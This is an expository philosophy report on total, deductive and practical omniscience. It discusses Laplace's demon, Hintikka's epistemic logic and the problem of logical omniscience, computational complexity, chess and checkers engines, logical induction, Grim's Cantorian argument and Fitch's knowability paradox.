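# Deductive versus practical omniscience: knowing everything and knowing enough to answer what people care about

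## What omniscience can mean

Omniscience, from the Latin for "all" and "knowledge", is complete or maximal knowledge. Most of the philosophy about it concerns God, whom Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers have usually taken to know everything. Jain philosophers accept that some human beings can become omniscient too. Logicians encountered a related idea in the 1960s, when they began to model what a person knows and found that the people in their models knew everything that followed logically from what they knew. Outside philosophy, people say that an oracle, a spy agency or a future computer would "know everything", but they seldom specify what "everything" covers.

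"Omniscience" can refer to at least three ideals. Total omniscience is knowing every true proposition. Deductive omniscience is knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. Practical omniscience is being able to answer every question that people care about, accurately enough and in time. An agent can have one of these and still be far from having another.

### Every truth

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, the standard definition makes a being S omniscient just in case "for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p". In symbols, with $K_S\,p$ for "S knows that p":

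$$\forall p\,(p \rightarrow K_S\,p)$$

A proposition is what a sentence expresses, as distinct from the sentence's words. "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" express the same proposition, while "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition depending on who says it. According to the most widely held account, a proposition is true if it corresponds to a fact.

Knowledge requires more than true belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* describes a man with a broken compass whose needle spins freely. When a stranger asks him the way north, he spins the needle and it happens to stop at north. He now has a true belief about where north is, but he doesn't know it, because his evidence is worthless. Philosophers disagree about whether good evidence, a properly working faculty, or something else turns a true belief into knowledge. For this report,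 it is enough that luck doesn't count, so a guesser who happened to be right about every proposition would still not meet the definition.

Two possible amendments would change little. Requiring S to know which propositions are false adds nothing, because for every false proposition there is a true one saying that it is false, and S already knows that. Requiring S to have no false beliefs also adds nothing, provided that nobody can believe the denial of something they know.

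Some philosophers of religion want a weaker notion. On comparative definitions, a being is omniscient if nobody knows more than it does, or if nobody could know more. The first version is easy to satisfy, since the best-informed inhabitant of a badly informed world would qualify. Others define omniscience as a supreme power to know, regardless of how much the being has used it so far. Part of the motive is to deal with theological problems, such as whether God can foresee free choices. Outside theology, these definitions are mostly useful as a warning that people use "omniscient" both for knowing every truth and for merely knowing more than any of us, which is a far weaker claim.

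### Every consequence

Deductive omniscience concerns the relation between what an agent knows and what follows from it. S has it if the following holds for all propositions:

$$\text{if } K_S\,p_1,\dots,K_S\,p_n \text{ and } p_1,\dots,p_n \text{ together entail } q, \text{ then } K_S\,q$$

Some propositions entail another when they cannot all be true and the other false.

The phrase "deductive omniscience" is used in a debate about the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief, which seems to imply that ordinary thinkers are deductively omniscient, though they plainly aren't. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a paper in that debate, distinguishes deductive from logical omniscience. A logically omniscient thinker knows every necessary truth, meaning every truth that could not have been otherwise. A deductively omniscient thinker knows everything that follows from her beliefs.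 Other writers use "logical omniscience" for both. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* uses it for a whole class of closure conditions, which are rules under which knowing some things automatically brings knowledge of others. "Deductively omniscient" can also loosely mean "knows everything", but this report uses only the strict sense because the loose one loses the distinction that makes the phrase useful.

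Under deductive omniscience, anyone who knew the axioms of Peano arithmetic (a short set of basic principles about the counting numbers) would have to know all its theorems, which Parikh (2007) calls absurd in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, lists more everyday failures, including not knowing the 12th digit of pi, blaming the cashier for the wrong change after miscounting it, and making a stupid move at chess. In each case the person already has, in some sense, everything needed to get it right. A deductively omniscient agent would never fail in this way. Stalnaker himself remarked that it makes no sense to think of such an agent as computing, because it would have nothing left to find out.

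Total omniscience includes deductive omniscience. If S knows every truth, and some truths entail q, then q is true, so S knows q.

The reverse is false, because an agent can be deductively omniscient without knowing anything about the world. Suppose an agent knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, everything that follows from them, and nothing else. It knows that there are infinitely many primes, and whether any given thousand-digit number is prime. It doesn't know whether it is raining, or even that rain exists, and further deduction won't help because nothing about the weather follows from axioms about numbers. An agent that knew only the truths of logic would also be deductively omniscient.

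A large stock of facts, on the other hand, doesn't bring its consequences with it. Suppose a traveller has memorised a perfect almanac for a tidal island. Low water on the 9th is at 15:05 and the next low water is at 03:30. The causeway is passable for two hours either side of low water. The evening train reaches the mainland end at 17:30. Together these entries imply that a passenger on that train can't walk across until half past one in the morning. The traveller knows every entry, and books the train along with a table for dinner on the island. (An almanac of all truths would list the bad news about dinner as well, and someone who knew the whole of it would be totally omniscient. The traveller's almanac is accurate, but it isn't that long.)

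The almanac is invented, but lapses like this are common. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* takes a similar case from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. Two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One fills in the letters. The other can't think of a word, although she could answer at once if asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT.

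Stalnaker gives a simpler version that involves no psychology. A machine takes in two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, the two readings determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing in the machine responds to that fact. If both components are wired to an exclusive-or gate, a device whose output depends on whether its two inputs differ, the machine can act on whether the sum is odd or even. The gate adds no information about the numbers and only combines the two readings. Few philosophers dispute that people can similarly fail to combine information they already have, though they disagree about how to describe the failure.

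### Enough for the questions people ask

A patient who says her doctor knows everything about kidneys means that the doctor has the answers that matter, which is not quite either ideal. This report uses "practical omniscience", which is not an established term, to mean having the answers that matter on every subject. Two Buddhist accounts of omniscience are distantly related. In the fifth century, the commentator Buddhaghosa took the Buddha's omniscience to be a capacity to know whatever he turns his mind to, and the philosopher Dharmakirti held that the Buddha knows only what is relevant to liberation. Both tied omniscience to something narrower than all truths, but neither had in mind the questions of people in general.

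An adviser that can answer every question a doctor asks it meets the practical ideal of omniscience relative to that doctor. The doctor might ask which of two drugs is safer for a patient with failing kidneys, how likely a shadow on a scan is to be cancer, or whether to operate now or wait for the next test. The adviser isn't totally omniscient if it doesn't know how many hairs the patient has, and it isn't deductively omniscient if it hasn't worked out most of what follows from the pharmacology it knows. The full practical ideal requires answering everybody's questions, which is a much larger demand but still doesn't require knowing every truth.

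Each qualification in the definition needs a threshold before anyone can measure it. "Accurately enough" allows rounding and probabilities, since "about one in five" may be all the doctor needs to hear about the shadow. "In time" excludes an adviser that would not get the dose right until next week. The definition requires an ability to answer, but the answers need not count as knowledge in the philosopher's sense. The man with the broken compass still fails, because he would probably be wrong if the stranger asked again tomorrow.

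Deductive omniscience doesn't imply practical omniscience. The arithmetic agent would be useless on a hospital ward, and even a perfect reasoner who had memorized every medical textbook couldn't tell a doctor a patient's potassium level without a blood test.

Total omniscience comes much closer, but it can still fall short. Philosophers distinguish occurrent knowledge, which a person has in mind at the moment, from dispositional knowledge, which a person would bring to mind if the matter came up. A being might know every truth dispositionally but need a century to bring any one of them to mind. If that still counts as knowledge, the being is totally omniscient but would be no help to the doctor.

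### Laplace's intelligence

The most famous picture of a mind that knows everything combines knowledge of the facts with the ability to deduce what follows from them. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of an essay published in 1814, the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the positions of everything in it at one instant, and that is also vast enough to analyse these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as it sees the past. Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

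Laplace's intelligence starts from a snapshot of the universe and a set of laws, and deduces everything else, from ancient eclipses to next Tuesday's weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas denied that God deduces conclusions from premises, whereas the philosopher George Mavrodes conjectured that all of God's knowledge is inferential. Laplace's intelligence is nearer to Mavrodes's God, except that it needs the snapshot to begin with.

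Laplace's picture assumes that the state of the world at one instant, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other instant. *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) argues that Laplace did not derive this from his mechanics. He never proved that the equations of motion have unique solutions, and could not have, because the necessary theorem came later. He relied on general philosophical principles, including the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a cause. Laplace's intelligence knows how every body moves, but this amounts to knowing every truth only if all other truths follow from those about forces and positions, which is a substantial thesis in its own right.

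*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) divides the demon's abilities into three. Observational omniscience is the ability to determine $x_0$, the true state of a system now. Dynamical omniscience is the ability to formulate $\varphi_t$, the true rule that carries any state to the state a time $t$ later. Computational omniscience is the ability to calculate $\varphi_t(x)$ for any state $x$ and any time $t$, arbitrarily fast. This third ability is the deductive one, but it is narrower than deductive omniscience because it covers only calculations within a model.

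They then give the demon two apprentices, both with unlimited powers of calculation. The Senior Apprentice has the true law but only imprecise observations. The Freshman has imprecise observations and a law that is slightly wrong. Their task is to forecast a fish population in a pond, where $r_t$ is the density in week $t$ as a share of the maximum. The Freshman uses

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

while the true law is

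$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \varepsilon\,\tfrac{16}{5}\,r_t\,(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3)$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Over a single week the two laws never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting densities compatible with what the apprentices could observe and ran all of them forward under both laws. After two weeks and after four, the two spreads of outcomes overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they were almost completely separate, and the Freshman was giving high probability to things that did not happen and very little to what did.

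This is one starting point in a toy model, although Frigg and colleagues also offer a general mathematical argument for nonlinear models. It is an excellent example of deduction without knowledge. Whatever follows from known truths is true, but the Freshman is deducing from a false belief, so perfect calculation only takes his predictions further from what happens in the pond, and more computing power would not help him.

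The Senior Apprentice can't say what the density will be in week eight, so she is not omniscient about the pond. But her probabilities remain as informative as her observations permit, and Frigg and colleagues consider such forecasts good enough for placing bets, setting insurance premiums or making public policy. She can therefore give people what they need when they ask about the pond for purposes like these.

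Laplace was heading the same way. He thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined, and he turned at once to probability, which he applied to "the most important questions of life". *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) calls the demon a straw man, on the grounds that Laplace's real point was the need for probability in the face of ignorance. "Straw man" seems a little strong, because Laplace did believe that a molecule of air moves as regularly as a planet, and he used the intelligence to measure what we are missing. But his essay certainly does move on to probability. His own showpiece is Alexis Clairaut's forecast of the return of Halley's comet. After immense calculations, Clairaut predicted that the comet would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759, and it did so on 13 March. Laplace counted the forecast as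 verified, and it was accurate enough for anyone who wanted to know roughly when to look for the comet.

When people claim that a powerful enough mind would know everything, or that no mind ever could, "everything" could mean every truth, every consequence of what the mind already knows, or only the answers people want. We need to settle which one they mean before weighing the evidence.

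## What knowing every logical consequence would require

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed analysing knowledge in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Logicians, computer scientists and economists still use his analysis, although it implies that everyone is deductively omniscient.

### The derivation

On this analysis, knowing something means being able to rule out the alternatives. A woman who looks out of the window and sees rain can rule out every world in which it is dry outside her house. She can't rule out worlds that differ only in what somebody in Peru had for breakfast, so she doesn't know about the breakfast. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, "agent a knows that p" means that p is true in all the worlds that a considers possible given her current information. If $W_S$ is the set of worlds that S cannot rule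 out, then

$$K_S\,p \iff p \text{ is true at every world in } W_S$$

Deductive omniscience follows in four steps.

1. Suppose that S knows p. Then p is true at every world in $W_S$.
2. Suppose that p entails q. Then there is no possible world at which p is true and q is false.
3. So q is true at every world in $W_S$.
4. So S knows q.

The same steps work with several premises, because if S knows each of them, they are all true at every world in $W_S$. They also work with no premises. A truth of logic holds at every possible world, including the ones S can't rule out, so S knows it without having learned anything.

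The traveller with the almanac can rule out every world in which any of its entries is false. In all the remaining worlds, a passenger on the evening train has a long wait before crossing, so according to the model the traveller knows about the wait.

The derivation applies however hard it is to see that p entails q, so it covers a thousand-page proof as well as a one-line inference. Restricting S's knowledge to the obvious consequences of what she knows doesn't help much, because if she always takes every obvious next step, she also takes the one after that, and a long proof is just a series of such steps.

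Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, agreed that the assumption of logical omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and that it seems to be a grave objection to his whole approach. The assumption causes problems in analyzing encryption, for example. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy while recovering them from their product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard. The product is public and the primes follow from it, so a deductively omniscient eavesdropper would know them and could read everybody's messages. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, mention this among several cases where the standard model is no use, because the purpose of the analysis is to reason about an adversary who can't factor large numbers.

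### What the idealisation is for

Scientists often use false assumptions. A physicist, for example, can reasonably ignore friction when there is little of it. Alan Turing took roughly this view of deductive omniscience, calling it a very useful assumption in many circumstances, but one that people too easily forget is false.

The possible-worlds model leaves out all reasoning. Stalnaker defended the theory for decades, but he found it hard to see what a logic of knowledge could be for if it ignored reasoning. His defence relies on treating a belief's content as the division it makes between worlds that fit it and worlds that don't. A mathematical proof never rules out a possible world, so in this sense the person who finds one gains no information, only the ability to use information she already had. The model therefore describes what information a person has, and we need a further theory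 to explain which of it she can use for which purpose.

Schwarz explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. He says that at no point could she have answered "oh, I didn't know that". Some other apparent failures of omniscience are ignorance about words, as when a man in a T-shirt knows how warm it is but doesn't know whether to call it 50 degrees Fahrenheit. But ignorance about words doesn't explain his daughter's case, or a chess player's failure to notice a mate in two.

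The further theory is difficult to supply, as an example from Stalnaker shows. Most people can work out whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but far fewer can say what the prime factors of 1591 are. The same information answers both questions, so whether a person can get at it depends on what she is asked, and we can't divide her information into a part that she can get at and a part that she can't. One proposal, which Stalnaker developed, is that people keep their information in separate fragments and reason perfectly within each one. Schwarz objects that a typical person can put together two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this.

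Other philosophers defend deductive omniscience as an ideal that real people fall short of, as they fall short of perfect honesty. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that this view is indefensible on any interpretation of "ideally rational". At the least, the ideal is a poor guide to conduct. An omniscient reasoner would be certain what the 87,653rd digit of pi is, but a person who imitates that certainty without looking the digit up has a 90% chance of being wrong.

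### The price in computation

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given mathematical statement is true. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that this is impossible. No mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "every" and "some"), whether it is valid, meaning true however we interpret its non-logical words.

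A machine can generate proofs forever, and any sentence that follows from its premises will turn up eventually. But if a sentence doesn't follow, the search may never end, and whoever is waiting can't tell whether to wait longer. At any moment the machine has found only finitely many of the infinitely many consequences. In the standard models of knowledge, agents also know when they don't know something. Such an agent would therefore know, for every sentence, whether it followed from the agent's premises. If those premises are a rich enough set of first-order sentences, no machine could give all of those answers.

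Propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and the like, is easier in principle. To check whether a sentence is valid, we can write out every combination of truth and falsehood for its parts. But n parts give 2ⁿ combinations, so 300 parts give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Nobody knows a method for checking propositional validity that is fast in every case. Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A fast method for propositional validity would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including solving giant Sudokus and factoring large numbers. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Most experts believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this.

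In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, rather than whether it has a proof at all. A computer can always settle this by trying every string of up to n symbols, but for n = 1000 the stars would burn out long before it finished. Gödel pointed out that if there were a much faster method, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

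Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that computational demands like these belong in the theory of knowledge and aren't just a matter for engineers. He starts from the claim that much of what we call knowledge is having a method for answering a very large set of questions, rather than knowing single propositions. Somebody who asks "Do you know Spanish?" is asking about such a method. Aaronson suggests adding that the method must work "in a reasonable amount of time". The puzzle about 1591 then looks less mysterious, because most of us know a quick way to multiply but not a quick way to factor, and there is no contradiction in that.

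He also shows that an agent's knowledge can be closed under rules without the agent being omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham gave rules for building quickly computable functions. The rules start from simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allow a limited kind of repetition and any combination of functions already built. Applying them as often as we like gives exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. So an agent could know how to compute everything that these rules generate and still be unable to factor large numbers, assuming that factoring is hard.

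Aaronson raises several good objections to his own proposal. One is that any question belongs to many families of questions. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if we treat it as a question about large numbers in general, and trivial if we notice that the number ends in 0. He also thinks that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and that it is little help when we want to know only whether one fact determines another, however long the chain of reasoning between them. We can answer that question with Hintikka's model, so we can accept Aaronson's point and still keep Stalnaker's notion of information for other purposes.

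### Checkers, chess and useful performance

The rules of checkers and chess determine the result of either game if both sides play perfectly. Anyone who knows the rules and is deductively omniscient therefore knows that result.

In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They had worked on it with dozens of computers, on and off, since 1989. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof needed only around 10¹⁴ of them, or one in five million, because showing that a player can hold the draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. Their program could secure at least a draw from the start of the game, but it wasn't deductively omniscient about checkers, because the rules also determine the value of every other position and the program hadn't worked out most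 of those.

Nobody has proved whether perfect play in chess leads to a draw or a win for one side. Aaronson estimates that computing perfect play would take very roughly 10⁶⁰ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10²⁴ times the present age of the universe to finish. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and for about twenty years no human has had a serious chance against the best engines.

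Even without solving chess, we can tell that engines have missed consequences of its rules. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, and had won 25 with White and 3 with Black. A perfect player can't lose with both colours from the same starting position, so Stockfish must have made at least one mistake that lost it half a point or more. But it was still far stronger than any grandmaster, and a player who wanted to know what to do in a difficult position would have been foolish to ignore it. Stockfish was adequate for that question without being deductively omniscient, but it would have been no use to a mathematician who wanted a proof that White can or can't force a win.

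Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, generalises from cases like this in his essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Some critics of AI risk argue that many important problems are computationally hard, so extra intelligence must bring steeply diminishing returns. Gwern replies that such hardness results mostly concern the worst case and are a poor guide to how useful a system can be, because it may meet easier cases, accept an approximate answer or find a way around the problem.

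Chess supports his view. Perfect play on an n × n board provably requires a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, but we can't infer from this how hard perfect play is on the ordinary board, let alone how well a program can play without being perfect. Aaronson gives another example. A person sees at once why you can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with at most one in each, but when the problem is translated into propositional logic, large classes of algorithms provably take exponential time to establish this, because they keep trying one arrangement after another. The difficulty comes from their method, so the result is weak evidence about what a better reasoner could do.

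It is also hard to conclude from complexity theory that machines will do no better than people, because, as Aaronson stresses, the problems theorists call intractable seem at least as hard for humans as for computers.

But Gwern's reply doesn't cover everything people want to know. Almost all complexity theorists believe that some problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case, and modern cryptography depends on this. Someone who chooses an encryption key picks a hard case on purpose, and the answer may be worth a great deal of money. A clever system might still get the message by stealing the key or finding a flaw in the software, and Gwern could fairly count that as success. If it can do neither, being excellent at most problems won't help. So the reply rebuts the argument that hardness makes machines weak, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could answer every question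 that matters, let alone achieve deductive omniscience.

### Weaker models of knowledge

Logicians have tried to describe reasoners who know only some of the consequences of what they know. Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches.

| Model | S knows p when | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | p is on a list of sentences that S knows | The list |
| Awareness | p is true at every world S can't rule out, and S is aware of p | The sentences S is aware of |
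| Algorithmic knowledge | S's algorithm returns "Yes" when given p | The algorithm |
| Impossible worlds | p is true at every world S can't rule out, and some of these may break the laws of logic | The impossible worlds |

The syntactic model avoids omniscience by letting any list of sentences count as what S knows, so S may know "it is raining and it is cold" without knowing that it is raining. Aaronson calls this sort of solution vacuous because it doesn't help explain how or why anyone knows anything. Kurt Konolige's better version starts from a few sentences and generates the rest with rules of inference that are reliable but may be too weak to derive everything that follows.

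Awareness models suit cases in which a person lacks a concept. William III of England could have an opinion about whether England could avoid war with France, but he had never heard of nuclear weapons. The claim "England can avoid war with France" is true in exactly the same worlds as the claim "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France." In Hintikka's model William must know both claims or neither, but in an awareness model he can know the first without the second.

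*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026), which adapts the William example from Stalnaker, develops a related idea by assigning a topic to every sentence. An agent is ignorant whether p is true if she doesn't grasp its topic, or if p is true in some of the worlds she can't rule out and false in others. This accounts for William's ignorance. But a truth of logic is true in all of those worlds, so an agent can be ignorant of it only if she doesn't grasp its topic. Someone who understands all the concepts in a difficult theorem of logic therefore doesn't count as ignorant of it, and the model doesn't capture failures that come from the difficulty of working things out.

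Algorithmic knowledge deals with those failures directly and is a natural choice for security. In a standard model by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an eavesdropper can take apart any message he intercepts and decrypt whatever he has the key for, but he can't crack a code. He knows a message if his algorithm can derive it in these ways. The drawback is that we need to specify an algorithm. If Alice is worried that Eve has read her message but doesn't know what methods Eve uses, algorithmic knowledge is of little help. It also replaces "she knows that the number is prime" with a somewhat different claim, "this particular test reports that it is prime".

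The impossible-worlds approach comes closest to describing how ignorance feels. Suppose that Alice doesn't know whether a large number n is prime. She seems to be considering two possibilities, one in which it is prime and one in which it isn't. One of them is impossible, but she doesn't know which. However, the approach lacks a clear account of what the worlds are. In Schwarz's chess example, a player makes a move that allows mate in two. He knew that his opponent's bishop could move to the crucial square, so he presumably wasn't imagining a situation in which it couldn't. Schwarz finds no plausible description of the impossible world in which the move was safe, and he thinks the approach treats a failure to access knowledge as if it were ignorance. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* argues that both of Hintikka's replies to the problem fail, and that a related proposal by Max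 Cresswell, once repaired, becomes a model based on sentences, the kind that defenders of possible worlds had wanted to avoid.

Halpern and Pucella show that if we allow an agent to rule out every genuinely possible world, all four approaches can represent any finite collection of known sentences, even contradictory ones, so no general law of knowledge holds. This avoids the absurd prediction that people know all the theorems of arithmetic, but it also loses the sensible prediction that someone who knows two simple facts will usually know what plainly follows from them.

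The approaches differ when we add probabilities. An awareness model gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent, while a model with impossible worlds can give them different probabilities. The probabilities of p and not-p can then add up to more or less than 1, and the only remaining restriction is that each lies between 0 and 1. This describes confused people realistically, but it doesn't tell us how a limited reasoner ought to assign probabilities.

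Another strategy is to limit only one kind of reasoning. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) limit how far agents can reason about what others know about what others know. They apply this to the muddy children puzzle, in which several children have mud on their foreheads and can see every forehead but their own. An adult announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anybody knows that they are. With k muddy children, a child who solves the puzzle must be able to reason to a depth of at least k − 1, and must know that she can. But a sentence of ordinary propositional logic has depth zero, so even the shallowest agent in the model knows every valid one, including those with 300 parts.

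### Putting prices on unproved claims

A reasoner who can't work out an answer can still have a sensible degree of confidence in it. For most large numbers n, a person with no way to compute the digits of pi should think it about 10% likely that the nth digit is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then the statement that it's a 7 follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The theory requires that if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A, so we must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, then by the same reasoning we must be at least that sure that it isn't.

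*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of work they released in 2016, offers a standard that a limited reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ and has to buy or sell shares in φ at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

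A trader is a strategy for buying and selling to profit from mistakes in the prices. It must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses don't. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit it. The older betting arguments for probability theory required that nobody at all could make a sure profit from the reasoner. Only a logically omniscient reasoner could guarantee that, because a bookmaker might know a theorem that the reasoner didn't.

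Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, for one n after another. A trader can sell it a share each time. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader pays out an average of 10 cents a share and keeps 20, so its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor can't keep making this mistake, so its prices must approach 10 cents unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. Similarly, if the price of a single sentence kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so the price must eventually settle.

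The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover of this kind. Its prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, the sentence's price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which seems right for a question that deduction from those axioms will never answer.

This is a considerable achievement, because a single condition yields most of what people had wanted from a theory of uncertain mathematical reasoning. It still gives much less than practical omniscience, because a computable reasoner can be slow and all these guarantees concern the long run. A trader can make only a limited profit from any finite number of mistakes, so a reasoner could set ridiculous prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion. A patient who needs to know by Thursday whether to have an operation couldn't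 rely on the criterion alone. Garrabrant and colleagues call their solution partial.

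## Why no one can know every truth

Total omniscience includes deductive omniscience, so the undecidability of first-order logic rules it out for any machine. Several arguments conclude that even a mind without computational limits couldn't know every truth, or at least that some knowers can't know certain truths. These truths are often peculiar, and it isn't obvious that anyone would care about not knowing them.

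### More truths than any set can hold

In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, proved that every set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets, counting the whole set and the empty one. Cantor's proof also covers infinite sets. Suppose we could give each member of a set one of its subsets as a partner, leaving no subset without a partner. Some members will belong to their partners and others won't. Let D be the subset containing exactly the members that don't belong to their partners, and let d be the member whose partner is D. If d belongs to D, then d doesn't belong to its partner, which is D. If d doesn't belong to D, then it meets the condition for belonging to D, so it does belong. Both cases are contradictory, so no such pairing exists. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

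In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, turned Cantor's theorem against omniscience.

1. Suppose there is a set T of all truths.
2. Pick any truth, such as the truth that snow is white. For each subset of T, there is a further truth about whether this one belongs to it.
3. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
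5. So there are more truths than members of T, and T leaves some of them out.

Grim concluded that there is no set of all truths. He thought an omniscient being's knowledge would form such a set, so he also concluded that there is no omniscient being.

Plantinga and Grim (1993) debated this by letter in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, agreed that there is probably no set of all truths, but he didn't see why an omniscient being would need one. The claim "every proposition is either true or not true" is about all propositions, and it makes sense whether or not they form a set. In the same way, a being could know every true proposition even though those propositions don't form a set. The standard definition of omniscience, which begins "for every proposition p", doesn't mention sets either.

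Grim objected that logicians explain "every" by specifying a set of things for it to range over. On this account, a claim about everything is true if *every* member of the set fits it. Plantinga replied that this explanation can't give us the meaning of "every", because it uses the word.

Grim then restated his argument without sets. For any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and nothing else, we can call the things that have it t's. If we pair each t with a property, we can describe the diagonal property of being a t that lacks the property paired with it. No t can be paired with this diagonal property, so there are more properties of t's than there are t's. Each of these properties has its own truth, at least the truth that it is a property, so some truths aren't t's.

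Plantinga denied that the diagonal property has to exist. Some descriptions of this kind fail to pick out any property. For example, "the property of not applying to itself" would apply to itself if and only if it didn't. He found it much easier to give up the diagonal property than the claim that every proposition is true or not true. Grim replied that a description that picks out no property is still a description. There is a truth for each description, so the argument can start again with descriptions in place of properties.

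One of Plantinga's objections was that Grim's position undermines itself. Grim seemed to be concluding that no proposition is about all propositions, but that conclusion is itself about all propositions. Any valid argument for it would also need a premise about all propositions, and no such premise exists if the conclusion is true. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and did not assert the general conclusion. Instead, he proposed to take each supposedly omniscient being as it was presented and look for a truth that it doesn't know. Plantinga thought that even these arguments would rely on claims about all propositions, and the exchange ended without agreement.

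Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's case decisive. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, also rejects Grim's argument, but on the grounds that being a truth isn't a legitimate way of sorting things into kinds. Plantinga seems to have the stronger case on omniscience. If Grim's argument worked, it would count equally against "no proposition is both true and false", which nobody is going to abandon. But Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which diagonal properties to reject, and he admitted that giving them up has drawbacks.

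Whether Grim's argument is right matters little outside philosophy. It produces truths of the form "the truth that snow is white belongs to this collection", where the collection may be infinite and impossible for anyone to list. A question that somebody asks is a finite string of words, and people will presumably ask only finitely many. A being could answer all of them correctly without knowing which collections of truths its answers belong to.

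### Truths that learning destroys

The logician Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that produces a much simpler unknowable truth. (The idea came from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church.) Suppose that p is true and S doesn't know it. Then the following is also true:

$$p \wedge \neg K_S\,p$$

In words, "p is true and S doesn't know that p". S cannot know this, for the following reasons.

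1. Suppose that S does know it, so that $K_S(p \wedge \neg K_S\,p)$.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So $K_S\,p$, and also $K_S\,\neg K_S\,p$.
3. Nobody can know something false. So from $K_S\,\neg K_S\,p$ it follows that $\neg K_S\,p$.
4. Now S both knows p and doesn't know p, which is a contradiction.

Suppose a man has a tumour and doesn't know it. His doctor can know both of these facts, but he can't. If she tells him, he learns that he has a tumour, and it is no longer true that he doesn't know it.

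The argument also works if we read K as "somebody, at some time, knows that". Suppose nobody ever finds out how many flies were in the room where Napoleon died. The number was either odd or even. If it was odd, then "the number was odd and nobody ever knows it" is a truth that nobody can ever know.

Only the second step requires S to draw an inference, and it is a very simple one. The syntactic model of knowledge doesn't guarantee that S will draw even that inference, so Fitch's argument fails in that model. But this looks more like a defect of the model than a way to avoid the argument's conclusion.

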